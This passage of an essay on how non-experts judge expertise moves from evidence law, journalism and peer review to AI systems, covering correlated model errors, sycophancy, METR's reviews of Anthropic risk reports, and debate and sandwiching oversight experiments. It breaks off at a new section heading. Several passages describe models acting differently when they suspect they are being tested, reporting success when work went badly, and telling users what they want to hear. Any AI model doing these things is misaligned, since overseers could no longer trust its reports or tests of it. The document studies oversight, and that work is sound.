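Rule 702 leaves a gap when a non-expert presents the evidence. If an expert relies on an artificial intelligence (AI) program, the judge can ask her why she trusts it. But a police officer might run a photograph through face-recognition software and report the match without knowing how the software works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to him because he offers no opinion of his own.

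The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. It would apply Rule 702's conditions to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and the committee received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem to solve yet, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said prosecutors, among other people, were already presenting such evidence without experts.

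Commenters also disagreed about whether a court should ever admit an AI system's output without an expert to explain how the system works. Some thought unbiased validation tests could be enough, which would mean judging the system by its track record. In May 2026 the committee settled on a revised draft that would ordinarily require an expert and would let a court accept other proof only "in exceptional circumstances". It would also require advance notice to the opposing party.

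The advisory committee did not recommend adopting even the revised draft of Rule 707. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June 2026 the committee above it sent the rule back for further study, along with the separate problem of deepfakes. The advisory committee then scheduled a symposium for October on whether the country needs such rules at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version of the rule is more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as slowly moving towards shelving the project.

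Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a different solution, proposed by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. Witnesses generally cannot repeat in court what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which statements to admit. The committee had doubted that hearsay law would help, because its remedy is cross-examination and a lawyer cannot cross-examine a program. Federal courts have not yet adopted either solution.

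### Whom journalists call

Journalists often have to pick an expert in an afternoon, without a set rule for choosing. The Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time reviewed research on their choices and interviewed colleagues for the Reuters Institute. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, Time (2025) cites a study of nine countries in which experts made up 26% of the sources in online news, 19% in print and 10% on television.

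Journalists tend to rank university researchers above think tanks and campaign groups, which they expect to be biased. But they also want someone who is nearby, free at short notice, good at explaining things and willing to give a clear opinion. One of their main criteria is whether other journalists have already used the expert. Earlier research often found only a weak link between scientists' expertise and their appearances in the media. In Germany, though, reporters covering Covid-19 tended to choose scientists with a lot of expertise in the crisis.

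Journalists save time by quoting experts whom other journalists have quoted, but this makes an expert's fame poor evidence of her knowledge. If ten newspapers quote her because an eleventh did, only the eleventh chose her independently, just as Goldman's guru and his followers have only one independent opinion between them. Readers who see her name everywhere may think that many editors have checked her expertise.

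The political scientist Erik Albæk found that journalists sometimes settle on a conclusion and then look for an expert who can legitimise it. If the first expert they call won't support it, they can try another. Suppose only 20% of the experts in a field would support a claim. A reporter willing to call five of them at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one who does (1 − 0.8⁵). Readers see one professor agreeing with the article and have no way of knowing how many others the reporter called first.

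The wish for clear opinions can also favor less accurate experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored thousands of predictions by political and economic experts and found that, on average, they did about as well as random guessing. The most confident forecasters, who explained everything with one big idea, did slightly worse than guessing. Yet Tetlock thinks the press prefers these experts because they tell simple stories with few caveats. He also found that better-known experts were less accurate. Newsrooms rarely notice, because hardly anyone compares old predictions with what happened. Time suggests that newsrooms could keep scores and consult them before choosing whom to quote.

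Kai Kupferschmidt, who covers infectious diseases for *Science*, keeps calling scientists until he stops hearing anything new. He has a degree in molecular biomedicine but says it does not equip him to judge a leading virologist. Although he can't say which of ten virologists is best, he can find ten whom their colleagues respect and learn what they think of a claim one of them has made. When the first new variants of the Covid-19 virus appeared, he briefly felt that he had more pieces of the puzzle than any of the researchers he was calling.

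This is better than counting experts, because Kupferschmidt can ask each of them for reasons and notice when several are relying on the same study. But it takes far more time than most reporters have, and he admits that he risks absorbing his sources' biases and no longer looking for new ones. Zvi Reich, who studies journalism, suggests a compromise in which reporters choose a "shadow board" of advisers for every field they cover, before any particular story comes up. They would then make this difficult choice when they had time to make it well and no conclusion they wanted someone to support.

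Reich once wrote that criteria like Goldman's gave some grounds for optimism about journalists' choices, but he now says they work only "arbitrarily". The political philosopher Alfred Moore told Time that there are "no shortcuts", because reporters cannot avoid judging some of the substance when they decide whom to quote and how to describe a dispute. Kupferschmidt's experience partly supports this. His method is contextual, but without some knowledge of biology he would struggle to recognise when he had stopped hearing anything new.

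### Managers from a neighbouring science

Managers of large physics projects are closer to the experts they judge. Gary Sanders trained as a particle physicist, then managed the construction of the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors and later the project to build the Thirty Meter Telescope. In both jobs, most of the work he had to approve was outside his specialty. He and Harry Collins described this kind of management in *They Give You the Keys and Say 'Drive It!'* (2007).

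They called the skill such managers use "referred expertise", by analogy with referred pain, which a person feels in one part of the body although the cause is in another. It is skill learned in one science and applied indirectly to another. A manager who has built particle detectors may know little about telescope mirrors, but she has seen what happens when a team promises to fix a fault by a certain date. She also knows what a good answer to a technical question sounds like and how specialists behave when they are stuck.

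Referred expertise does not fit neatly on either side of Kutrovátz's distinction. It is not knowledge of mirrors, but a person can hardly get it without substantial knowledge of something similar. A manager also risks trespassing if she assumes that mirrors will behave like detectors. The risk is smaller when she uses her experience to question the specialists than when she uses it to overrule them.

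Managers have a better chance than judges of learning from experience because they find out whether they were right. A detector that does not work is hard to overlook. But Collins and Sanders described the skill without measuring it, and one of them was describing his own career. A test would have to compare projects led by former scientists with similar projects led by professional managers.

### Referees and grant panels

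Journals and funding agencies mostly rely on reviewers in the same field. Referees can assess a paper's substance, so in principle they do not need to know who wrote it. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues tested whether knowing makes a difference. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known research associate, Sabiou Inoua. Some referees saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some no name.

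| Name on the paper | Referees who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua | 65% |

More than 20% of those who saw Smith's name recommended accepting the paper, compared with fewer than 2% of those who saw Inoua's.

It is reasonable to expect a better paper from a Nobel laureate, but an editor asks referees for information she can't get from the title page. If she already knows that Smith wrote the paper, and his name has also influenced three referees, she will count his reputation four times and may believe she has three independent assessments of the work. The experiment shows that the same paper's prospects depended heavily on the name on it. It can't show which group of referees judged the paper correctly, because nobody knows how good the paper was.

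Reviewers may also disagree when they all see the same information. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. They collected ratings and written critiques from 43 reviewers of 25 applications. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were on average no more alike than ratings of two different applications. The reviewers also disagreed about the applications' strengths and weaknesses, and about how much a given number of weaknesses should lower a score.

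These applications were all fairly good, since every one had eventually won funding. Reviewers would probably agree more if the set included hopeless ones. Panels may therefore be able to reject weak proposals even if they cannot rank strong ones, which is mostly what agencies with little money have to do.

Adding reviewers helps only if they agree at least a little. Let r be the correlation between two reviewers' scores, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average score of k reviewers:

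reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.43 and twelve give 0.75. If r is 0, as Pier's team found, the reliability is 0 however many reviewers the agency asks.

The NIH has since changed how its reviewers use contextual knowledge. Reviewers used to give separate scores for the investigator, the research environment, and the project's significance, innovation and approach. Since January 2025 they have only had to say whether the team's expertise and resources are sufficient for the work, without scoring them. The agency wanted to reduce the influence of reputation. The change makes sense if credentials are more useful for ruling out unqualified applicants than for ranking the rest.

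### Whether peers and outsiders judge differently

Kutrovátz denied that evaluations by peers and by outsiders differ fundamentally, though he accepted that they might differ in important ways. One of his reasons was that even peers take some of a colleague's work on trust. He also cited the sociologist Helga Nowotny, who holds that expertise never concerns purely technical matters or addresses only fellow experts.

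Huber's experiment and the evidence from mock jurors both support him. Huber's referees could read the paper but still relied heavily on the author's name, while the jurors paid attention to the substance when they could follow it, so the two groups judged more alike than their titles suggest.

Goldman gives the strongest reason to think they still differ in kind. He draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who described how scientists "calibrate" one another. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's claims with her own opinions about the subject. In indirect calibration, she relies on the opinions of other scientists she has already calibrated directly. Both methods start from the scientist's own opinions, so a novice cannot use them.

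Calibration is less of an advantage than it may seem, because a scientist who trusts colleagues for agreeing with her will trust the wrong ones if she is mistaken. Kahan's participants did something similar when they judged a climate scientist by his conclusion. Calibration is still worthwhile because a scientist's own opinions are usually better founded than a layperson's, though this is a difference of degree.

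Still, removing contextual information affects jurors much more than referees. The referees who saw no name could still read the paper and reach a verdict, sound or not. A juror who heard complicated testimony from an anonymous witness, without knowing her training, her standing or who was paying her, would have almost nothing to go on. Kutrovátz is right that most real judgements mix the two kinds of knowledge in varying degrees, but for any particular claim, a person can either check it or has to rely on someone who can, and peers can check many more claims than outsiders. It therefore makes sense for a journal to hide an author's name from referees, whereas a court that hid a witness's credentials from jurors would take away one of the few things they can use.

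## Which criteria carry over from human experts to AI systems

Suppose the council stops asking engineers about the old bridge and buys an AI system that analyses sensor readings and photographs of the girders. The system recommends letting lorries use the bridge, and a roads officer with no engineering training has to approve or reject the recommendation. She is an overseer, a person responsible for judging an AI system's work or conduct. The system's work is esoteric to her in Goldman's sense, as Ames's and Boyd's opinions were to the councillors.

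*Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust* (Seger, 2022) compares a novice facing an expert with a user facing an AI system, and asks how either can have a justified belief in the answer. Fuller explanations may not help. A doctor could explain her reasons for a cancer treatment in enough detail to prove it right, but the patient would probably not know enough to recognise the proof.

### Whether an AI system can be an expert

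Philosophers disagree about whether the comparison between AI systems and human experts is sound. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) describes the account of Rico Hauswald, who wants to define epistemic authority so that AI systems can have it. Hauswald points out that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or give no testimony.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) treats an authority as something that is in a much better position than the user to know about some field and can help the user learn about it. He thinks some AI systems, such as the best diagnostic programs, meet this definition, and he calls them artificial epistemic authorities.

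Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that high accuracy is not enough to make an AI system an expert, because expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack. But they allow that a person who uses a system well can form a hybrid with it, and that the hybrid can be an expert. This is little help to the roads officer, because if the hybrid's expertise depends partly on what she brings to it, she still needs to know whether she is using the system well.

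Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, attacks the analogy between human experts and AI systems, rejecting the idea that both are "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. Defenders of the analogy say that laypeople cannot see how an expert reaches her conclusions either, so they may trust an opaque AI system in the same way. Ross (2022), for instance, compared opaque systems with highly trained specialists, whose judgements people routinely accept as well grounded. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to Boisseau that the analogy was meant to show only that AI systems can be sources of authority and trust, not that they are experts. They add that something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

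The roads officer can leave much of this unsettled, because for her purposes a sign only has to track the truth, whatever kind of thing the system is. A thermometer, for example, can have a good track record without being an expert. Bell suggests treating an AI system as if it were a human witness, purely as a model, and checking where the resemblance holds.

Boisseau's objection does matter for how far she should defer. If a system is more reliable than its user, there is a case for adopting its answer outright, because mixing in her own opinion would tend to make the result worse. Lange objects that users may then wrongly assume that the system has already taken account of everything they know. He would have users defer by default but reconsider in four situations:

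- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

The officer could apply most of this list without learning engineering. For example, she may know that a lorry hit one of the bridge's piers after the last photographs were taken, which is relevant information the system doesn't have. She would have more trouble with the first item, because she would have to find out whether the developer tested the system on her kind of bridge.

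### Arguments from a system trained to please

The officer can ask the system for its reasons and look for the faults that the councillors noticed in Ames. Contradictions are easier to find in an AI system than in a person, because she can ask the same question fifty times in different words. If the system approves the bridge for 40-tonne lorries but not for 30-tonne ones, she can tell without knowing any engineering that at least one answer must be wrong.

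An argument without visible faults is weaker evidence. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People rate or compare answers, and the training makes the highly rated kinds more common. If the raters cannot tell a sound argument from one that merely looks sound, the training rewards both. The AI researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that non-experts cannot reliably reinforce expert thinking because they cannot reliably recognise it. Such training could have much the same effect as the coaching that worried Guerrero, without anyone intending it.

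The same pressure applies to a system's account of its own work. An AI agent may spend hours on a task and then produce a one-page summary, which is often all the overseer reads. If raters prefer summaries that report success, training will favour such summaries even when the work has gone badly. An overseer is safer asking for the records behind the summary and checking a few of its claims at random.

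Lange also says that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can warn a listener about a human expert. This is less true of current language models, because many of them write out their reasoning and express uncertainty. But developers can train models to do these things too, so the officer needs some evidence that the system is right less often when it says it is unsure.

### Evaluators in place of examiners

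An AI system has no career, licence or colleagues who have known it for years. It may have passed exams written for people, but a pass means less for a machine. An engineer who passes an exam on steel bridges can usually do many related things that the exam did not test, such as noticing that someone has mixed up two photographs. Examiners take this for granted with people, but nobody can assume it of an AI system, whose abilities may be distributed quite differently.

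Outside evaluators now do part of the examiners' job for AI systems. They test a system, or review the developer's own tests, and publish what they find. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that trust in AI systems should rest on demonstrable competence, testable claims and good epistemic conduct. A layperson could hardly establish any of these without help. An evaluation goes out of date faster than a degree, because the developer may replace the system a few months later with one that behaves differently.

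Relying on evaluators brings back Brewer's regress, since the officer now has to decide which evaluators to believe. But evaluators are people with employers, reputations and past judgements that somebody can look up, so all the criteria for human experts apply to them directly. Ordinary contextual knowledge is probably most useful to an overseer for judging evaluators.

It also matters who answers for a mistake. A surgeon's licence is informative partly because she can lose it. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that opaque AI systems are a problem for the widely accepted view that scientific knowledge depends on networks of trust between people. An AI system can't lose a licence, though its developer can lose customers or a lawsuit.

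### Models that make the same mistakes

The officer might ask several AI systems her question and see whether they agree. Their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, because developers train AI models on overlapping text, by similar methods, and sometimes build one model from another.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on questions with known answers. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models based on the same language model did so 97% of the time, but a Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A layperson who checked for a shared developer, as one might check whether two scientists share a laboratory, would have counted these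 two models as independent. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so choosing better models does not make them more independent.

When AI models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one. A user who knew the models' track records would have done better to ask only the best one.

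*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the same problem in forecasting. Three models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, predicted the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of r, their average forecast is as good as that of a smaller number of independent forecasters:

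effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Forecasters | Error correlation | Three are worth | However many are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2 | 2.1 | 5 |
| AI models | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Bad luck may explain part of the correlation between the models' errors, since every well-informed forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance errs in the same direction if it happens. But people face the same bad luck, and their errors are much less alike. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Kim's results give no reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent.

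*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of panels of AI judges whose title gives its result, "Nine judges, two effective votes". By the formula above, nine judges would be equivalent to two independent judges if their errors had a correlation of about 0.44.

Disagreement between models is more useful to the officer. If two systems that nearly always agree give different answers about her bridge, at least one is wrong, and she has good reason to call in an engineer.

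### Sycophancy as a trained bias

Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressure. But training could still bias a model, because the company that trains it needs customers and the people who rate its answers have their own opinions.

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training on human feedback can produce it, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model's answers can therefore lean in a predictable direction even if it has no interest in the outcome. Bell lists sycophancy among the features that affect whether people are justified in relying on language models.

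Suppose, using invented figures, that a sycophantic system endorses the user's opinion 95% of the time when the opinion is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the officer's opinion starts with a 50% chance of being right, the system's agreement raises that chance to only 61%, while its disagreement lowers it to 11%. The system's disagreement is therefore much more informative than its agreement, just as a sponsored study is more informative when its result is unwelcome to the sponsor.

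The officer can test for this bias, though no declaration of interests will reveal it. She can ask about the bridge in one conversation as someone who wants to ban lorries, and in a new one as someone who wants to keep them. If the recommendation changes with her stated opinion, she should disregard both answers. This test would rarely work with Ames, who would remember the earlier conversation. She can also avoid much of the problem by asking before she gives any opinion.

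### Plentiful records and unfamiliar tasks

Track records carry over best, because they are quick to build. In an afternoon, the council could show an AI system photographs of 1,000 old bridges and compare its answers with what later happened to the bridges. All copies of the system also share one record, whereas two graduates of the same university each need their own. Robertson (2025) reports in *AI, Trust and Reliability* that the philosopher Sam Baron thinks people can appropriately trust a system nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than a critic has allowed.

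However, the system must not have seen the outcomes of the old cases during training. If its training data includes the fate of those 1,000 bridges, a high score may show only that it memorized the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* addressed this risk by repeating its analysis on 414 questions that showed no sign of having leaked into the training data, and the correlation between the models' errors hardly changed.

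Rare failures are a problem even with a clean test. A system that makes a serious mistake in 0.3% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without one:

(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

An AI system that passes all 1,000 tests could therefore still have a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 30 serious mistakes in 10,000 inspections. Even this limit holds only if the later inspections resemble the tests. People tend to give AI systems new kinds of work as soon as the systems can do the old kinds, so an overseer often has to judge a system on tasks for which it has no record.

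Recent models often show signs of suspecting that they are being tested, and a system might behave differently when it does, a problem with no close parallel in the record of an astronomer or a mechanic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges as a limitation in its *Risk Report* (2026) that this awareness may be more common than it believes. The awareness probably distorts tests of conduct more than tests of skill. Knowing that it is being tested won't help a system identify a cracked girder if it lacks the skill, but the system could follow rules during the test that it would break elsewhere. The council could reduce the problem by running the system alongside its engineers on real bridges for a year and scoring its answers before anyone relied on them.

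### METR's review of Anthropic's report

Few readers can check Anthropic's August 2026 report. In one section, Anthropic argued that misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Its argument is a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it has not discovered is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment.

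Much of this support is of a familiar type. Anthropic's experience with its earlier models, for instance, is a track record, and it helps only if the new models resemble the old ones. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. It deserves very little weight as a second opinion, since any fault in Claude that Anthropic missed could also affect the review.

In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an outside review titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording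 and improved some of its methodology, but did not change its conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and less on safeguards or on training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

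A layperson can learn a good deal from this without being able to assess any of the tests. The reassurance depends mainly on what the models could not yet do, so it will weaken as the models improve. The criticisms deserve more weight than the agreement, because METR made them about a company that could have stopped their publication. The point about monitoring shows that someone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic.

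METR sometimes disagrees with Anthropic. If it always agreed, as Carr does with Boyd, its agreement would still be weak evidence. In October 2025, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. But in May 2026, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models that automate research and development. In November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

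*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only powers that Anthropic could take away. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's criticisms a month later show that these ties do not prevent it from finding fault, but the ties could still have softened its best guess, and no outsider can tell by how much.

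Even when a reviewer sees more evidence, readers may still be unable to check it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see far more non-public evidence than the October reviewers had used. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. METR also considered much of the hidden evidence open to several interpretations, which is a reason to be less confident in its conclusions.

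### Handing over work one cannot judge

METR's reviewers know a lot about AI. Wentworth argues that an overseer without such knowledge cannot get useful help from an AI system, at least with alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

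Wentworth thinks the client's ignorance causes three kinds of failure. The client may misunderstand a truthful answer. He may also choose the wrong expert, because it takes some expertise to tell a competent person from a confident fool. The same difficulty arises with an AI system, where the client chooses which behaviour to train or prompt. Finally, he may not notice that anything has gone wrong, and then he cannot improve by trial and error. Better AI systems do not solve these problems, so Wentworth advises people who hope to hand over alignment research to AI systems to learn more about alignment themselves. He thinks even partial knowledge would help.

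This amounts to rejecting Kutrovátz's proposal, at least for this subject. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who wrote that a person without taste cannot recognise a good designer from a portfolio, nor rely on awards or past jobs, because those depend on fashion. If Graham is right, contextual knowledge does not help clients who cannot judge the work themselves.

A later reviewer, writing beneath Wentworth's essay, replies that checking an idea is easier than inventing one. If that were generally false, the reviewer argues, a person who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, and good ideas would never win an argument against bad ones. The reviewer therefore expects some value from handing over the work if people move slowly, examine each proposal and guard against deception, but thinks a reckless company might ask its own AI system for a plan and follow it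 too confidently.

The reply works better for METR than for the roads officer. Checking a proposal may take less skill than producing it but still more than a layperson has, as with a mathematical proof. Wentworth's argument also seems too strong as a general claim about delegation. Hardwig could tell whether his car still stalled, so he could learn by trial and error which mechanics to avoid.

Alignment research does not always give such a clear result. Researchers can see when a method for controlling today's models fails on those models, but a method meant for much more capable systems that nobody has built may not get a clear test until it is too late. *Can we safely automate alignment research* offers some reassurance by arguing that other sciences face similar evaluation problems, so there will be strong commercial reasons to solve them. It adds that mistakes in those fields may matter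 less, and that the solutions may arrive too late for alignment.

Contextual knowledge partly protects an ignorant client from Wentworth's third failure. Someone who cannot follow an alignment proposal can still notice that a system contradicts itself or changes its advice to match the user's opinion, or learn that an outside evaluator was unconvinced. These signs can reveal that something is wrong but cannot show that a proposal is right, so researchers have also tested whether weaker judges can supervise stronger systems, and they use proof checkers where a problem allows it.

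## Experiments with judges weaker than the system they judge

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. These methods are hard to test, because only someone who knows the right answer can tell whether a supervisor judged correctly. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test them, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the specialists' help, and the specialists score the results at the end.

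*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the design with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, along with a lot of outdated research and amateur opinion. People with no medical training have to get good advice from it without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. Doctors then check the advice those people accepted.

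These experiments directly test whether people can judge work in a subject they have not mastered. The participants are in much the same position as the roads officer, except that the researchers later find out whether their judgments were right. Kutrovátz assumed that good criteria lead laypeople to better choices, and experiments like these can test that assumption.

### Questioning the model

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used questions with known answers in place of specialists. Some were exam questions, up to professional level. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit kept participants from reading the whole story. Each question had four possible answers. Five people worked on each set of questions, but the researchers dropped one from each set because that person did better alone than the model.

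| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People questioning the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants used several tactics that needed no knowledge of the subject. They turned each possible answer into a true-or-false question, asked it in a fresh conversation and looked for inconsistencies. They came to trust the model on single facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up. Unlike a real overseer, they saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked.

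In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and doubted that cross-examination explained the whole gain. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have done well partly by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. They may also have talked longer about the harder questions. But if Recchia's team is right, the gain will shrink as models become able to answer every question their users can.

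The team then ran its own experiment with 192 people, who answered two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time. They scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to it. They would have scored 75%, the model's own accuracy, by always copying its answers.

The participants therefore had a rough idea of the model's track record and would have done better by always accepting its answer. But a supervisor who always defers never catches a mistake, so it also matters how well people judge when the model is wrong. The half of the participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, though not significantly better overall. The researchers also read 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had originally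 got it wrong. In 40 of them, the person caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia's team warns that looking for contradictions would fail against a model whose mistakes were consistent.

In a second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They scored 74%, or 73% if the model had also suggested what to look up. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Ten other people, who never saw the model's answers, scored 73% using only web searches. Two of the ten beat all 106 freelancers, though two others did worse than nearly all of them. A group of ten is too small to prove much, but overseers might judge better if they research a question before reading the system's answer.

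### How debate is meant to work

Recchia's two-sided arguments were a short version of a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. Two equally capable AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, in which they can point out flaws in each other's case.
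4. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

In most experiments, researchers assign the two systems opposite answers to defend. A judge with far less knowledge may still be able to choose between the answers, because each system has an incentive to point out what the other has left out.

A mathematical example from the paper shows how this could let a weak judge settle a hard question. Suppose Alice claims there are 83,000 primes below 1,048,576, when there are really 82,025. The judge can add and test whether a single number is prime, but cannot count that many primes.

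Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the figures is wrong too, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime and finds that Alice was wrong. If she had given the correct total, Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

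Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If only one system gave answers, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers are quick to check.

Because people are not algorithms, the proposal depends on an assumption that the proof does not cover: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Goldman's indirect justification also infers that a conclusion is true from its defender's better performance in argument, but he took the performance as a sign that the winner knew more. Here both sides know the same, and the winner's advantage is supposed to come from being right. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds in a given setting. It could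 fail if Bob knew that Alice's total was wrong but could not tell which half contained the error.

### Debates about a hidden story

The first experiments with human judges, in 2022, found that short debates did not help them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) relays some possible reasons. The debates were short, and the judges could not question the debaters. The judges could also read parts of the text under discussion, which reduced the debaters' advantage over them.

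In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debating team, to act as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning an adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage, apparently because GPT-4 used evidence poorly and argued badly for wrong answers.

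A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story question, with stronger models and better arguments. This time the AI debaters did help the judges.

| Help available | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan's team also made the systems more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. This supports the assumption that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. It also partly answers Guerrero's worry about coaching, which seems to do less harm when both sides are coached.

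But these judges lacked information rather than skill. Anyone who had read the story carefully could have answered the question, and the debaters' quotations gave the judge some of the missing text in plain English. The roads officer, by contrast, already has the photographs of the girders but cannot interpret them, so another photograph would not help.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations with AI judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every kind of task when the researchers chose at random which answer the adviser defended. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only on tasks where the judge could not see the text, and results on other tasks were mixed. Some of debate's early success therefore probably came from debaters quoting the text to the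 judge.

### Judges who lack the knowledge

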